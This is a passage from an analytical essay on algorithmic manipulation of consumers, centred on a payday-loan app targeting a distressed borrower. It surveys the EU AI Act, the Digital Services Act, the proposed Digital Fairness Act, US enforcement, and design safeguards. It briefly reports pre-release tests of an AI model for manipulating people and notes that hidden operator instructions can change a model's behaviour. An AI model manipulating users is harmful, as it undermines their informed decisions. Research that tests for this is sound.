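Differential privacy doesn't stop a company from applying what it has learned from some people to others. Suppose 10,000 customers share their records, and 60 percent of those with low balances and repeated late-night logins go on to miss a payment. The lender can assign Ruth, who fits this pattern, a 60 percent risk even if she refused to contribute her records. Medical research offers a good defence of learning general patterns. Studies of volunteers showed that smoking causes cancer, and few people think they violated the privacy of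 smokers who didn't take part. But the lender still needs Ruth's own balance and login times to apply the pattern to her, and she can reasonably object to that use of them.

The knowledge is also one-sided. Yeung emphasises the difference in power between users and companies whose algorithms are opaque and usually protected as trade secrets. A defender of the companies can answer that people pay doctors and mechanics because they know more than their customers, but the lender's advantage is knowing when Ruth is likely to give in. Customers do have online reviews and price comparisons, and companies know individuals less well than their advertising suggests, as the weak predictions of personality and survey answers showed. If Ruth thinks the lender has broken the law, she must identify the company responsible, prove what it did and perhaps what it intended, and find a court willing to hear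 the case, as Müller points out.

People who know they are being watched may also avoid harmless things. If Ruth learns that late-night logins count as a sign of distress, she may stop checking her balance at night or looking for advice about debt, much as people seem to have searched less for sensitive subjects after the Snowden revelations. Conformity can be valuable when the rule is public and narrow, as it is when speed cameras make drivers keep to the limit. But when people have to guess what counts against them, they have reason to avoid much more than anyone wanted to discourage.

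### Boosting as a rival

Critics of nudging have proposed "boosting", which aims to make people better at choosing rather than steer them towards a particular choice. Krpan and Urbaník trace the proposal to a 2017 paper by Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff. While a nudge might hide the loan button at night, a boost might teach Ruth to multiply the fee by the number of fortnights she is likely to need the money. If she needs twelve weeks, she will pay six fees of $45, or $270, and still owe the original $300. She can use the same method on any other loan, even after she has deleted the app.

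Boosts largely avoid the charge of manipulation, because they work only if people understand and choose to use them. Some of the skills they teach also last. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer reported in 2001 that people who learned to reason about risks by counting cases (for example, 10 people out of every 1,000) kept the skill better than people who learned a formula for probabilities.

Financial education usually has a modest effect on everyday behaviour. In 2014, Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer pooled 201 studies of financial literacy and education and found that education explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in people's financial behaviour, and less among people on low incomes. Even long courses had almost no effect after 20 months. In 2022, Tim Kaiser and colleagues pooled 76 randomised experiments and found a larger effect, an improvement of about 0.1 standard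 deviations. The two results are fairly close, because 0.1 percent of the variation corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations between groups of equal size.

Boosting also requires time and attention, which Ruth lacks at two in the morning. Software can try a new message every night, and she would need to learn to handle each new tactic. Boosting doesn't remove the need for defaults either, since an employer who teaches staff about pensions still has to decide what happens to those who never fill in the form. Whoever designs the lessons also chooses which skills to teach, so a lender's course on borrowing might well leave out the multiplication.

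Krpan and Urbaník suggest letting people decide which of their own behaviours to change and which technology to use, after reading how each method works and how good the evidence for it is. For someone who has decided to eat fewer sweets, they imagine augmented-reality glasses that spot chocolate before the wearer does and hide it, or make a worm appear in it. The worm would be an illusion designed to disgust the wearer, but the wearer would have asked for it. Similarly, Ruth could tell her app one calm afternoon never to offer her credit after ten at night. This would protect only people who foresee their own weak moments, and only if the company, which earns money from the loans, followed the instruction.

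## What can law and design do to limit it?

Ruth's instruction not to offer her credit after ten at night would protect her better if the company could face a financial penalty for ignoring it. The European Union has gone furthest towards such penalties. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that harm people by manipulating them or exploiting their vulnerabilities, but it might not prevent the loan offer at two in the morning.

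### Article 5 and the loan

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) applies only when four conditions all hold, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed decision and from that decision to the harm.

| Condition | Ruth's loan |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Met, if software learned when to make the offer |
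| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, because the price is accurate but the timing exploits her distress |
| The technique aims to impair, or does impair, people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Hard to prove for one borrower |
| Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | Doubtful for one $45 fee |

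The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques. The guidelines, which don't bind courts, describe them as aiming to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, often by exploiting biases or circumstances. On this reading, the ban can cover pressure that people notice but can't resist, so nagging might count. It can also cover software that learns manipulative tactics without anyone intending it to, as Ruth's app may have done.

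The company's own experiments could help prove the third condition. Suppose it made the offer at random hours, and 3 percent of customers accepted at noon but 8 percent at two in the morning. Then about five in eight of the night borrowers would not have borrowed at noon. Nobody could tell from the logs whether Ruth is one of them, but the ban also covers effects on groups.

The "significant harm" condition narrows the ban most. Ruth's fee works out at 390 percent a year, but paying it once is a small loss. Renewing the loan for months would cost her far more, and under the Act's preamble, harm that builds up over time counts. Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, takes a fairly broad view in *Forbudt brug af AI* ("Prohibited use of AI"), where harm can be serious either for one person or because it affects many. A hundred thousand customers paying one $45 fee each would lose $4.5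 million. But Article 5 doesn't ban manipulation that undermines people's reasoning but leaves them no worse off. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

Article 5(1)(b) fits Ruth's case better. It bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and it requires significant harm but not a manipulative technique. Under the guidelines, being over-indebted or temporarily unemployed can count as such a situation, but loneliness can't, because anyone may experience it. The ban might therefore cover Ruth because of her $40 balance, but not because of her sleepless nights. The guidelines give a similar example of a banned practice, an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial need.

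### Enforcement so far

Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and they have started slowly. In September 2026, Denmark's regulator announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). In May, Italy's data protection authority warned Myndoor, a start-up whose software inferred employees' stress from their workplace messages, that it might be breaking both the AI Act and data protection law. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* reports that the authority imposed no fine. That case concerned reading emotions at work, not manipulation.

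Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate AI models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These powers are separate from Article 5. Their first test concerned incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

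In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not roll back anything already in force, so the bans on manipulation and exploitation still stand. But it postponed the duties on many high-risk systems, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness, by 16 months to December 2027. It also banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that makes child abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

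### Deceptive interfaces in Europe

Another EU rule, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, applies even without significant harm. It bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke other parts of the Act.

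Article 25 applies only to platforms that publish what their users post, so it wouldn't cover a budgeting app. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would fill much of this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to every business that deals with consumers online. The worst offenders could face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force.

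The proposal would also ban ten designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. If Ruth refused the loan and the app kept asking, a regulator might not have to show that the nagging had distorted her judgment. The proposal would also broaden the idea of a vulnerable consumer to include people whose judgment is impaired by a specific misfortune or circumstance, which could cover having $40 and rent due on Friday.

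The timing of the offer is harder to regulate. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising protects only minors and sensitive data, such as health records. The general ban on manipulative interfaces might still cover the timing, though a regulator would have to argue that choosing when to make the offer is part of the interface's design.

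The proposal mostly requires an off switch for endless scrolling, autoplay and similar features. The Commission considered turning them off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, and fears a repeat of the cookie banner. The evidence on defaults supports this objection. Among people who told the Commission that they wanted action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred that users opt in to such features.

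### Cases and prices in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on older laws against unfair and deceptive practices and on a 2010 law about online subscriptions. Its largest case over deceptive interfaces ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC had accused Amazon of signing people up for Prime without their consent and making them go through four pages and six clicks to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule that would have made all subscriptions easy to cancel, because the agency had skipped a required step when writing it.

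The FTC would find it hard to challenge Ruth's loan as unfair. It would have to show that the lender's practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The lender would answer that Ruth could have closed the app. State limits on interest are simpler to apply because they don't require anyone to define manipulation. Illinois caps most consumer loans at 36 percent a year, which would limit the charge on $300 for two weeks to about $4. The lender would then gain little by targeting Ruth when she is most vulnerable.

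States have also begun to regulate surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer. This isn't a nudge, because it changes the price of an option, but it depends on the same predictions. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", after a federal judge dismissed a retailers' challenge on free speech grounds. Customers can't tell from the notice whether other people pay less. Maryland went further in 2026 by barring large food shops from using personal data to charge individual customers more. The EU's weaker proposal would ban harmful personalised prices only where the seller is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and sellers wouldn't have to find out.

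Juries have also begun to rule on addictive design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had been hooked on their products since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70 percent. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

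American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling. The verdict is compatible with feed experiments that find no average effect, because the jury had to decide whether the design was a substantial cause of one person's harm. Meta's share of the award was $4.2 million, about 11 minutes of its revenue, so the verdict matters more as a guide to what the many similar claims might cost.

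### What design could stop

Most of these laws take effect after a company has acted. Engineers can also limit what a system can learn or do, and each method stops something different.

In Noema magazine in November 2025, Martin Skladany proposed "datarails", limits on the data that models may learn from. A rule that kept bank balances and login times out of the model would stop the app inferring Ruth's distress directly. But the app might still find her by trial and error if it could record which customers accepted which offers, so the limits would have to cover those records too. Data limits would make it harder for companies to find receptive people, but would weaken their messages less, since tailoring the wording usually adds little.

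Auditors can look for manipulation from outside. Richard Mills, Stuart Mills and Cass Sunstein built ManipulationDetect, a browser plug-in that uses AI to spot, highlight and record potentially manipulative designs as a person browses (abstract in New Economics Papers, 2026). They built it because manual audits force a trade-off between time, cost and scale. It should work well on countdown clocks and hidden cancel buttons, which every visitor can see. But it would detect nothing wrong with Ruth's app if the test were run at noon on an account with plenty of money.

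To detect targeting, an auditor could create test accounts that differ only in their balance and login times. If the app offers the loan to 30 percent of the accounts that look distressed and 10 percent of the others, the auditor needs about 64 accounts of each kind, by the earlier sample-size rule. If the shares are 3 percent and 1 percent, the auditor needs nearly 800 of each kind. An inspector with the power to demand the company's logs could check for targeting without test accounts.

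Developers can test models for manipulation before release, as Akbulut and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Pro. They point out that causing participants real harm would be unethical, so such tests have to use small stakes instead. Testers therefore can't directly observe the significant harm that Article 5 requires. They can count manipulative tactics, but the count didn't reliably predict whether the model succeeded. Testers also learn little from a model without hidden instructions about what it will do when a shop adds them, as in the e-book experiment.

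Limiting how far ahead a system plans helps protect users' tastes only if the company applies the same limit to its product tests. The limit does not protect Ruth, because the loan brings in its fee within two weeks.

Letting users set the objective would help her more. She could ask the app to maximise her balance at the end of each month, and the algorithm would then offer an expensive loan only to avoid a larger cost, such as a late fee. The lender would lose the income from other loans, so it would probably offer this setting only if the law required it or customers paid for the app.

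A personal agent that reads Ruth's inbox and bank account could exploit her far more easily than a single lender could. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies trusted with personal data should owe people a duty of loyalty. A strict version would forbid the agent's operator from taking a commission on a loan that the agent recommends. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal in 2019, arguing that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Their objection is strong against a free social network but weaker against an agent that costs $20 a month, because its operator can make money from subscriptions. But the duty would bind only the operator, so an outside seller could still try to mislead the agent.

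### What rules can spoil or miss

Vague bans can discourage useful nudges. A lawyer who can't tell a manipulative prompt from a helpful one may advise a health app to drop both. Requiring people to opt in can also mean that fewer of them benefit. Reminding all the New York students about financial aid would have brought in about 1,500 extra applications. If only 30 percent of them had opted in, and they had responded like the rest, there would have been about 450. Lists of banned designs are clearer, but companies can invent designs that aren't on them. The Digital Fairness Act would therefore let the Commission add to its list of banned digital practices without new legislation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power and would extend it to offline practices. The Act would also ban attempts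 to get round its new digital rules.

None of this will deter a fraudster who already ignores the law and runs an open-weight model.

Governments have restricted themselves less than they have restricted companies. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Each member state decides whether, and how heavily, regulators can fine its public bodies. The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €1.5 million for an EU institution and at least €35 million for a large company. The Digital Fairness Act would cover only businesses dealing with consumers, so it wouldn't apply to a ministry's messages to citizens. The AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring by public authorities. But if a European government built a platform like Xinjiang's and courts accepted that it served only national security, the AI Act would not apply, and opponents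 would have to rely on constitutional and human rights law.
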